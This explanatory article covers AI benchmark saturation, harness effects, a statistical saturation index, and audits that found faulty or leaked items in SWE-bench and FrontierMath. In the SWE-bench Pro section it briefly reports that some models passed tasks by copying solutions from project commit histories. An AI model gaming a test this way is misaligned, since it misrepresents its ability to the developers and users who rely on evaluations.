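# When AI benchmarks and evaluations go out of date, and when to test again

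## What makes an AI evaluation out of date?

An AI evaluation is an organised test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to judge whether a new one is safe to release. Buyers use them to choose products, and regulators have started to rely on them too. An evaluation is out of date when it no longer supports the conclusions people draw from it about current AI systems. This can happen within about a year because models are improving so quickly.

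FrontierMath Tier 4 went out of date because the top AI models came to solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released this set of 50 mathematics problems on 11 July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each author spent some weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into one question whose answer a computer can check. The best model at the time scored about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the top models score so close to the maximum that nobody can reliably tell them apart. This history comes from 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report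 by the Chinese technology outlet known in English as QbitAI.

Most of the rise in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores came late. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, a record at the time, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The scores above 80% all date from the summer of 2026. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI found little sign that this access gave GPT-5.4 Pro an unfair advantage. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI could not see, a gap within the range of chance.

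### What a score measures

Tier 4 is a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and split each into the phenomenon its makers wanted to measure, the task they set, and the metric they used to score it. In GSM8K, a well-known older benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly. In Tier 4, the model has to submit a short computer program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, anything else earns none, and the score is the percentage of possible points earned.

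To test a model, testers have to write instructions, connect tools and set limits. This setup is called the harness. The harness in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lets the model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and stops it after 1,000,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example with a better prompt, more tools or more computing time.

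These choices can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same games, using two different harnesses. In the first, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the second, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew long. With the first harness, the score rose from 17.5% at the "low" computing effort setting to 62.7% at the maximum, though oddly the "none" setting gave 35.2%. With the second, the score was at least 96.7% at every setting.

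ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a plain harness, which tests every company's model under the same conditions, and a fuller one, which tests each model with the memory features its maker built for it. OpenAI had pressed for the fuller harness two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after the same two changes raised the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it is right that a benchmark score also reflects the harness.

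A score therefore measures one configuration on one date, which makes even Tier 4 results harder to interpret. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models kept reaching the limit, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven after an audit found errors. The 97.6% is OpenAI's own figure, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the best result across effort settings.

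The rise is real even allowing for the faulty problems. AI World, a news site, puts the starting score at 6.3%, which is three of the 48 private problems. Even if all 19 faulty problems were among those 48 and no model could have earned a point on them, three of the remaining 29 would be only about 10%.

### Validity depends on use

A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues use *construct validity* to mean the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of their own benchmark's construct validity. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), gives the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. This does not show that the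 model has a doctor's expertise, because passing exams is a small part of what doctors do.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) follows a tradition from educational testing that treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, rather than of the test itself. It expresses this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions, each of which can fail.

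ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2010 to test image-recognition software. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet was therefore still reliable for judging which of two methods was better, but not for predicting how many mistakes a company's software would make on new photographs.

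Current models also rank differently on different skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed GPT-6 Astra at a record 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematical ability. On Epoch's software engineering scale, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A firm that chose a coding assistant by its mathematics score would have picked the model that was weaker at coding, at least by Epoch's measure.

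Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula, an evaluation goes out of date when the measurement stays the same but an assumption that was true on the day of the test becomes false.

### The test, the result and the system

Anyone who uses an old score to judge current AI makes three assumptions: that the test can still distinguish between leading models, that the tested model is still one of them, and that the product now sold under that model's name is the same system. Any of these can be false even if the other two are true.

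The Tier 4 test is out of date, although OpenAI's 97.6% result for GPT-6 Astra is still valid. The current version has 41 private problems, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. A better model could gain only one more problem, and no one could distinguish that gain from luck. Comparing the strongest models now requires a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that no one had yet solved, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

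With ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the result went out of date before the test did. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Those scores are still accurate for those two models, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the plain harness. Anyone still citing the earlier scores to show that AI could not learn unfamiliar games was describing superseded models. In that harness, the test could still measure further progress.

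Sometimes a test and its result go out of date together. In October 2025 Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Across every run of every model it had tested, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that this share would level off below 70% no matter how many times the same models were run. That estimate applied only to GPT-5 and its contemporaries. It also relied on the uncorrected problem set, so faulty questions may have caused part of the apparent limit.

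A published figure can change within a day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a *Fortune* reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that five numbers had changed. One was the FrontierMath score of Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78%. Anyone who quotes such a table needs to note when they read it.

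Changes to the tested system are harder to notice because the name stays the same. At launch, GPT-6 Astra refused advanced cybersecurity requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to introduce less restrictive safeguards within weeks through a programme named Daybreak. Even a sound launch-day test of Astra's refusals could mislead someone who relied on it after that change. OpenAI also planned to make a new way of keeping notes during long sessions the default for Astra in Codex, its coding product. Memory settings affected the ARC-AGI-3 scores, so this change could affect Astra's performance too.

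Two systems can also share a name at the same time. According to OpenAI's footnotes, "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its table refers to the version in its API and work products, which differs slightly from the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### Earlier benchmarks that wore out

The modern benchmark dates from the late 1980s. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had funded ambitious AI projects for years without a good way to check whether any were making progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, DARPA settled on narrow problems, shared data and scoring on examples the researchers had not seen.

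ImageNet became the best-known benchmark of this kind. The lowest error rate in its annual challenge, which accepted a correct label anywhere among five guesses, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took the fall as a measure of progress in computer vision generally. Progress then slowed. On a stricter measure that counts only the first guess, the best system of 2021 had an accuracy of 91%, and the following year added just 0.1 percentage points, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). The Stanford team saw minimal progress that year on most of the 50 or so benchmarks it examined, and left some out of its annual report for that reason.

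Language benchmarks went out of date faster. GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018. Within about a year, models had overtaken the scores of non-expert humans, and in 2019 many of the same researchers released SuperGLUE, a harder replacement. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE by early 2021. A useful life of about a year is therefore not new, but it is striking that Tier 4 lasted little longer than GLUE, since specialists built it to be about as hard as an automatically graded test could be.

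### Remaining uses of a saturated test

A benchmark is informative about models that get some of its items right and others wrong. In July 2025, FrontierMath Tier 4 was too hard to rank most leading models. AI World reported that Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0%. The best models now score too high for Tier 4 to rank them, but it has become useful for comparing others. In OpenAI's launch table, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, solving ten fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra, so the test can still show that one capable model trails another. Tier 4 is probably still far too hard for a small model that runs on a phone. GSM8K may be a better test for such a model, even though it had largely stopped separating the leading models before FrontierMath existed.

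Old tests can also catch regressions, where a system loses an ability it used to have. A score near the ceiling helps here because there is less random variation to hide a drop. On 41 items, the standard error, a measure of chance variation, is about 2.4 percentage points for a score of 97.6% and about 7.8 for a score of 50%. If an update took a system from 40 correct answers to 33, its developers would have good reason to look for a fault, although an improvement would barely show. For routine checks, an old benchmark that uses few tokens also makes more sense than Tier 4, where a single item can use up a million.

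## When can a benchmark no longer tell the leading models apart?

Researchers usually call a benchmark saturated once it is no longer useful for comparing the best models, but they disagree about how to tell when this has happened. Some look for scores that match those of human test-takers, and others for scores close to 100%. Others check whether the differences between the leading models are larger than chance would produce. A benchmark can be saturated by one criterion and not by another.

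*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, turns the third approach into a numerical index and applies it to 60 language-model benchmarks. It is the most systematic attempt so far to measure how common saturation is. Its ranking of benchmarks seems fairly solid, but several of its conclusions about what causes saturation are based on little evidence.

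### Three definitions of saturation

Comparing models with human scores is the easiest test of saturation to understand. By that standard GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, was saturated within about a year. But a human score depends on who takes the test, and the same benchmark can have three different saturation dates for non-experts, experts and teams of experts. Akhtar and colleagues point out that good human baselines are often missing, inconsistently measured or impossible to obtain. Their more basic objection is that two models can both beat the human score and still differ clearly from each other, so the benchmark can still tell them apart.

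The gap between the best model's score and 100% can overstate how much room is left for a better model, because faulty questions can put the highest legitimate score well below 100%. A benchmark with little room left can still separate the leading models. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, has almost no room left above GPT-6 Astra, but it easily separates Astra from Claude Opus 5.

The third definition, from Akhtar and colleagues, defines saturation as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". They wanted a definition that refers to the best models of the day, works for different kinds of score, needs no outside estimate of the ceiling, and gives the same answer to anyone who starts from the same leaderboard. Human baselines and fixed targets such as 95% don't qualify because they rely on an outside estimate of the ceiling.

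In an earlier study, Simon Ott, Adriano Barbosa-Silva and colleagues mapped how AI benchmarks were created and became saturated in 2022. Akhtar and colleagues cite that study for a common pattern, in which scores on a popular benchmark rise quickly after its release and then flatten. They credit it with showing that saturation is common, but say that it did not define saturation quantitatively or analyse its causes.

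### Saturation and stagnation

Under the full definition, a benchmark is saturated only if the top models' scores are both statistically alike and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but still some way below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated.

A saturated benchmark needs harder questions to rank the best models again, but a stagnated one may recover without any change, because the next advance in AI may lift some models well above the others. The slides for Akhtar and Reuel's *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, an older puzzle benchmark from the same series as ARC-AGI-3, as an example of stagnation.

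Scores can also stagnate because of flaws in the test itself. A test can hide real differences between models if it has too few questions, a crude scoring rule or a repetitive pattern that every model has learned to exploit. Waiting for better models would not fix these flaws.

### How the index works

The saturation index uses a leaderboard's best score, s₁, and fifth-best score, s₅, both written as fractions, along with the number of items in the benchmark, n. Akhtar and colleagues chose five models because most of the leaderboards they used listed only about five to seven recent, capable ones. Using fewer models makes the result unstable, while using more starts to include models that aren't leading.

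The first step is to estimate how much chance affects a single score. Imagine a model that would answer a fraction s of all questions of a certain kind correctly. On a test with a limited number of them it will score somewhat above or below s. The textbook formula for the typical size of this error, the standard error, is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues change one thing in it, replacing n with an effective sample size of n^α:

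SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

The exponent α can be anything from 0 to 1, and they set it to 0.5, which makes the effective size the square root of the real one. A test of 400 items then counts as 20, and a test of 10,000 counts as 100. They shrank the sizes because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the real sizes, the largest tests would have such small standard errors that they would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

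The second step is to find the error in the difference between the two scores. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

SE_Δ = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α )

Dividing the gap between the models by this error gives a ratio of signal to noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

By the usual 95% convention, the two models are statistically alike if R is no more than 1.96. The last step converts R into a number between 0 and 1:

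S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index S is 1. S falls to 0.78 at R = 0.5, 0.37 at R = 1 and 0.02 at R = 2. Akhtar and colleagues divide the scale into five bands.

| Saturation index S | Band |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.01 | Very low |
| 0.01 to below 0.3 | Low |
| 0.3 to below 0.7 | Moderate |
| 0.7 to below 0.9 | High |
| 0.9 and above | Very high |

The error formula works for scores that are averages over a fixed set of items, such as the percentage of correct answers. Ratings from head-to-head contests, and scores from tests that allow a model several attempts, need their own estimates of error.

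### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 91%. The variance terms are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0819, which add up to 0.1294.

With α = 0.5, the effective size is 20 and the error of the difference is √(0.1294/20), or about 0.080. The gap of 0.04 is about half that error, so R is 0.50 and S is about 0.78, which puts the benchmark in the "high" band.

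With α = 1, the effective size equals the actual size, 400. The error shrinks to about 0.018, R rises to 2.22 and S drops to about 0.007. The same leaderboard is now in the "very low" band. R is also above 1.96, so the difference between the first and fifth models would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

With α = 0, which ignores the size of the test, S is 0.99 and the band is "very high". All three calculations use the same scores and differ only in the exponent.

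The exponent α has a large influence on the index because moving it from 0.5 to 1 multiplies R² by √n, which raises the index to the power √n. Here √n is 20, so the index falls from 0.78 to about 0.007, and the drop would be bigger for a larger test.

### Stable rankings, unstable bands

Akhtar and colleagues checked this kind of sensitivity by recalculating the index for all 60 benchmarks under different settings. Their rank correlation measures how well the benchmarks kept their order, with 1 meaning no change.

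| Change from the default setting | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that keep their band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third-best model instead of fifth-best | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order holds up well, so the authors conclude that the underlying signal is stable. They add that most band changes are between neighbours. Even so, 18.3% of 60 is only 11 benchmarks. This matters because people deciding whether to keep using a benchmark care more about whether it still works than where it ranks among the 60. The band seems to answer that question, but it depends heavily on a setting chosen for convenience.

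Five benchmarks that the authors use as examples show the effect. The table below gives the published index, which uses α = 0.5, and its last two columns apply the same formulas with α = 1. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. LiveBench is a regularly updated mixed test, TruthfulQA checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a large set of very hard academic questions.

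| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S at α = 0.5 | R at α = 1 | S at α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.6 | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 1.4 | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 2.9 | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.2 | below 0.001 (very low) |
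| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | 8.7 | below 0.001 (very low) |

All five benchmarks change band, and three move by two bands or more. The order stays the same. The ordinary 95% test separates the first and fifth models on three of the benchmarks, but not on LiveBench or MATH-500. LiveCodeBench is one of those three, yet it has a "high" saturation rating. This can happen on any benchmark with more than about 116 items, because the gap between the two models can then be large enough to pass the ordinary test and still small enough for a "high" rating at α = 0.5.

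The bands don't match the authors' own significance criterion either. At α = 0.5, R for Humanity's Last Exam is 1.23, below the 1.96 threshold, so by that criterion its top models are statistically indistinguishable. Yet the benchmark falls in the "low" band, and the authors describe it as having strong discriminative power.

Setting α to 1 may not be the right choice. The textbook formula covers only the error that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. Leaderboards often mix results from different harnesses, which adds error that more questions won't remove. But all the models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score, and its effect partly cancels out when the models are compared. Setting α to 0.5 discounts large tests in general without measuring either effect. Anyone who has the item-by-item results can do better by comparing two models question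 by question, in the same harness and over repeated runs. The index is more useful for scanning many public leaderboards when only the totals are available.

### The 60-benchmark study

The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found two more by searching highly cited papers. They then kept benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They dropped tests that use images or other non-text material, as well as benchmarks from the company documents that appeared in fewer than five of them. Finally, they added some benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English.

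A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size, answer format and known faults. A second person reviewed each entry, and the team then checked the entries against one another for consistency. The benchmarks in the final set are between 1 and 114 months old.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which is the headline result of "nearly half", and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. These counts apply only to the default setting. Raising α to 1 can only lower a benchmark's index, and lowering it to 0 can only raise it, so the count of 29 could be quite different under another reasonable choice. The count also depends on which models were on the leaderboards at the time. The paper's examples include GPT-5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

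Leaderboards can also mislead because they are incomplete. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many are out of date or leave out new models. A benchmark on which current models would all score 99% can still seem to tell them apart if its public leaderboard stops at an earlier generation. Missing entries can also make a benchmark look more saturated than it is, if the one model that would stand out has not been tested on it.

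### Age and size

Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, but this raw trend is not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. The figure for the youngest group seems more informative than the trend. More than four in ten of these benchmarks had already lost much of their power to separate the best models, which suggests that being new is not much protection against saturation.

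Their stronger claim about age comes from a statistical model that considers all the properties together, in which age and the number of items had the most consistent relationships with saturation. Once the model included age, citation counts no longer clearly mattered. The authors suggest that developers gradually optimise their AI models for any fixed target, which pushes the scores together. This is plausible, but the study compares different benchmarks at a single moment rather than following the same ones over time, so, as the authors accept, it cannot identify the cause.

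The selection rules may also have made age appear to matter less than it does. Developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark when it no longer makes their models look good or sets them apart. The study included old benchmarks only if they were still in use, so some of the most saturated ones may be missing.

The statistical model accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index. The authors calculated this figure on the same 60 benchmarks they used to build the model, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict the index for a new benchmark.

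Larger tests had lower saturation indices, but the number of items is part of the formula for the index. With α = 0.5, the 95% and 91% scores from the worked example give an index of 0.78 on a test with 400 items, and the same scores give 0.29 on a test with 10,000. Some relationship between size and the index would therefore appear in almost any collection of benchmarks.

The practical advice is still sound, because larger tests can detect smaller differences. At the usual 95% confidence level, a gap between scores of 95% and 91% becomes significant at a little over 300 items, while a gap between 95% and 94% takes about 4,000. Successive models near the top of the scale may differ by a single point, and many benchmarks are too small to detect that. The authors suggest adding more items or harder ones, and publishing scores for separate skills and the spread among the leaders as well as the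 top score.

### Who wrote the questions, and in what form

The paper's abstract says that expert curation affects how well a benchmark resists saturation, but the evidence in the body of the paper is weaker. Experts wrote 24 of the benchmarks, crowd workers 18, and computer programs five, while the other 13 combined human and automatic methods. The crowdsourced benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also older. The authors report that the expert-written ones resisted saturation better at comparable ages, and name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as two that remained unsaturated after long use. They conclude only that expert writing "may improve robustness", because they could not fully separate its effect from that of age. Expert questions also tend to be harder, so difficulty could explain the result just as well as authorship.

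The answer format made no visible difference. The study had 28 benchmarks with fixed options, such as multiple choice, and 31 that ask for a free answer, and the two groups were of similar age. This is one of the better-supported results because the groups are fairly large and balanced. It suggests that changing a multiple-choice test into a free-answer one will not by itself keep it useful for much longer, although it may improve the test in other ways.

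Once the authors accounted for age, benchmarks in several languages no longer looked more durable than English-only ones. The multilingual benchmarks averaged about 33 months old and the English-only ones about 49. Benchmarks with known faults were saturated more often than those without, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the effect of the faults is hard to separate from the effect of age. People have also had more time to find mistakes in older tests.

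### Private test data

Many benchmark makers keep their questions secret so that the answers cannot leak into training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and advise makers not to rely on secrecy alone. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel list private test sets among the measures that do not prevent saturation.

The study is too small to support that conclusion. An earlier version of the paper counted eight private benchmarks, but a later one counts only four, against 56 public ones. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a simple count of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks would have missed the usual 5% threshold, because chance alone would put all 29 saturated benchmarks in the public group about 6% of the time. Comparing the index values directly, as the study did, is more sensitive, but it still relies on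 only four private benchmarks.

With eight private benchmarks the same count could have detected complete protection. A substantial but partial benefit could still have gone unnoticed.

The advice may still be right. If models improve at a skill, they will also improve on private questions that test it, and FrontierMath Tier 4 reached its ceiling even though most of its problems were private. Keeping questions private mainly guards against contamination, which is a different problem from saturation. But the study cannot show that private questions fail to slow saturation.

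### Reading a plateau below 100%

The index's most important limitation is that it cannot show whether scores are near a benchmark's ceiling. The second condition in the definition of saturation requires that they are, but nobody knows where the ceiling is for most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead. This puts the best model at the ceiling by construction, and the second condition adds nothing to the first. The index therefore measures only how close the leading models' scores are to each other.

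LiveBench has a saturation index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, where the five best models all scored above 98%. But the leaders on LiveBench had bunched at about 79%, which the paper describes as stagnation rather than completion of the task. The 29 benchmarks with high scores on the index therefore include some that are stagnated under the paper's definition.

The opposite error is also possible. If the fifth-best model on FrontierMath Tier 4 had solved 30 of the 41 problems when GPT-6 Astra solved 40, the index would have been about 0.18, or "low". That would describe the spread fairly, but it would not show that the test could measure almost no improvement beyond Astra's score. Readers need the top score next to the index to catch either error.

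An independent use of the index shows how much its interpretation depends on outside information. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, however large. Majumdar defines this limit as the share of uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt can resolve. A sum has one right answer, so its limit is 100%. A request for a short story leaves much open, because readers want different things and the prompt cannot settle which of them is right.

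Majumdar looked for signs of such limits by applying the index, again with the top five scores, to benchmarks in coding, mathematics, question answering and writing. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks also had high saturation, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Among the question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, which are older and have more ambiguous questions, had levelled off well below a perfect score. SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, had high scores that were less tightly bunched.

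Majumdar takes the low plateaus in writing as a sign that part of the task cannot be resolved. Akhtar and colleagues would call the same pattern stagnation and allow that better models may break it. The index fits both readings equally well. An unreliable grader or an old leaderboard could also produce such a plateau. Majumdar uses the measure without testing it, so the analysis does not replicate the 60-benchmark study.

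Other evidence can help show whether a plateau comes from stagnation in the models or a limit in the test. If a new kind of model suddenly pulls ahead, as happened on the first ARC-AGI, the plateau was stagnation. If several generations of models stop at the same score while improving elsewhere, a limit in the test becomes more likely. For writing, skilled human judges could also grade the same texts independently. If they often disagree about which text is better, even an ideal writer could not score 100%.

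## When do faulty questions or leaked answers make scores misleading?

Benchmark scores can stop rising well below 100% because some questions are broken. The answer key may be wrong, or the grader may check for something the question didn't require. Either way, a model that does the work properly loses the point. The noise ceiling is the highest score a fully able model could honestly reach despite these faults.

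If 30% of the items in a 500-item coding benchmark reject correct answers, only 350 items are sound and the noise ceiling is 70%. A model that scores 78% has passed 390 items, including at least 40 faulty ones. If it also failed 20 of the sound items, it must have passed 60 faulty ones.

An obvious possible cause of those passes is contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. A model that remembers the expected answer can reproduce it even when the question leaves out a requirement. But the model may also have guessed the missing requirement from hints in the surrounding code, or the auditors may have wrongly called some items impossible. A score above the noise ceiling is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that answers leaked.

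Some faults inflate scores instead. A lax grader, for example, accepts wrong answers, but this doesn't lower the noise ceiling. To calculate that ceiling, auditors therefore need to count only the items that reject correct answers, not all "broken" items.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether models can repair real software. Each task comes from a resolved bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. To count as a success, the change must pass hidden tests, some of which came with the original human fix.

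Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when they announced models. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slowdown.

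OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, the tests for a new feature in a code-checking tool import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description covered. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests cover all three.

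Because 82 of the 500 tasks reject correct solutions, the highest score a model should be able to reach (the noise ceiling) is 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. The audit did not check the tasks that o3 solved reliably, but few of those can be impossible unless o3 had memorised the fixes.

A score below the ceiling can still include leaked answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If the record holder had passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks in the same way, it would have solved only about 373 of the 418 sound ones, and the total score would not have shown that about 45 sound tasks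 were still unsolved.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and argued that gains on it increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The examples it published are convincing evidence that models had seen benchmark material, but much weaker evidence of how many points this added to their scores or whether it helped some companies' models more than others.

### SWE-bench Pro

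OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. This benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has longer and more realistic tasks, and OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI retracted its advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

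The audit began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions, tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers judged each task themselves before looking at the automated analysis.

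OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests require details that the prompt does not specify. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

The maximum score on a test reported to be 30% broken is above 70%, because some of the faulty tasks have low-coverage tests, which don't stop a correct solution from passing. Excluding the tasks where this was the main fault from the 30% gives a better estimate of the maximum. OpenAI did not give the 70% figure.

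| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other broken tasks | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Estimated noise ceiling | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The two reviews found different numbers of broken tasks but imply almost the same ceiling on scores, about 76%. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed some tasks that should have rejected correct work, at least 26 by the agents' count or 36 by the engineers'.

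Some of these passes may be due to copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. Other passes may be due to lucky guesses about what a vague prompt meant, since a task with an unfairly vague prompt can still be solved.

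The true number of faulty tasks could be higher, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 that the filter passed. OpenAI also has a stake in how its models score. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that OpenAI published the audit in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. An audit by someone who doesn't sell coding models would be more convincing, although OpenAI was criticising a benchmark that it had itself promoted.

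### FrontierMath

FrontierMath had at least as many faults as SWE-bench, even though mathematicians wrote its problems specifically as a test and other experts checked them. SWE-bench's tasks came from ordinary software projects and were not written as test questions.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After a human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Its changelog lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

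The 42% covers the whole benchmark. In Tier 4, the hardest part, the figure is 38%, or 19 of 50 problems. Readers can check a Tier 4 score they see on social media against the number of private problems. The corrected version has 41, so each is worth about 2.4 points, compared with about 2.1 for each of the 48 in the old version. A score of 99% isn't possible in a single run of either version, so it would have to be an average over several runs, a score on a different set of problems, or a mistake.

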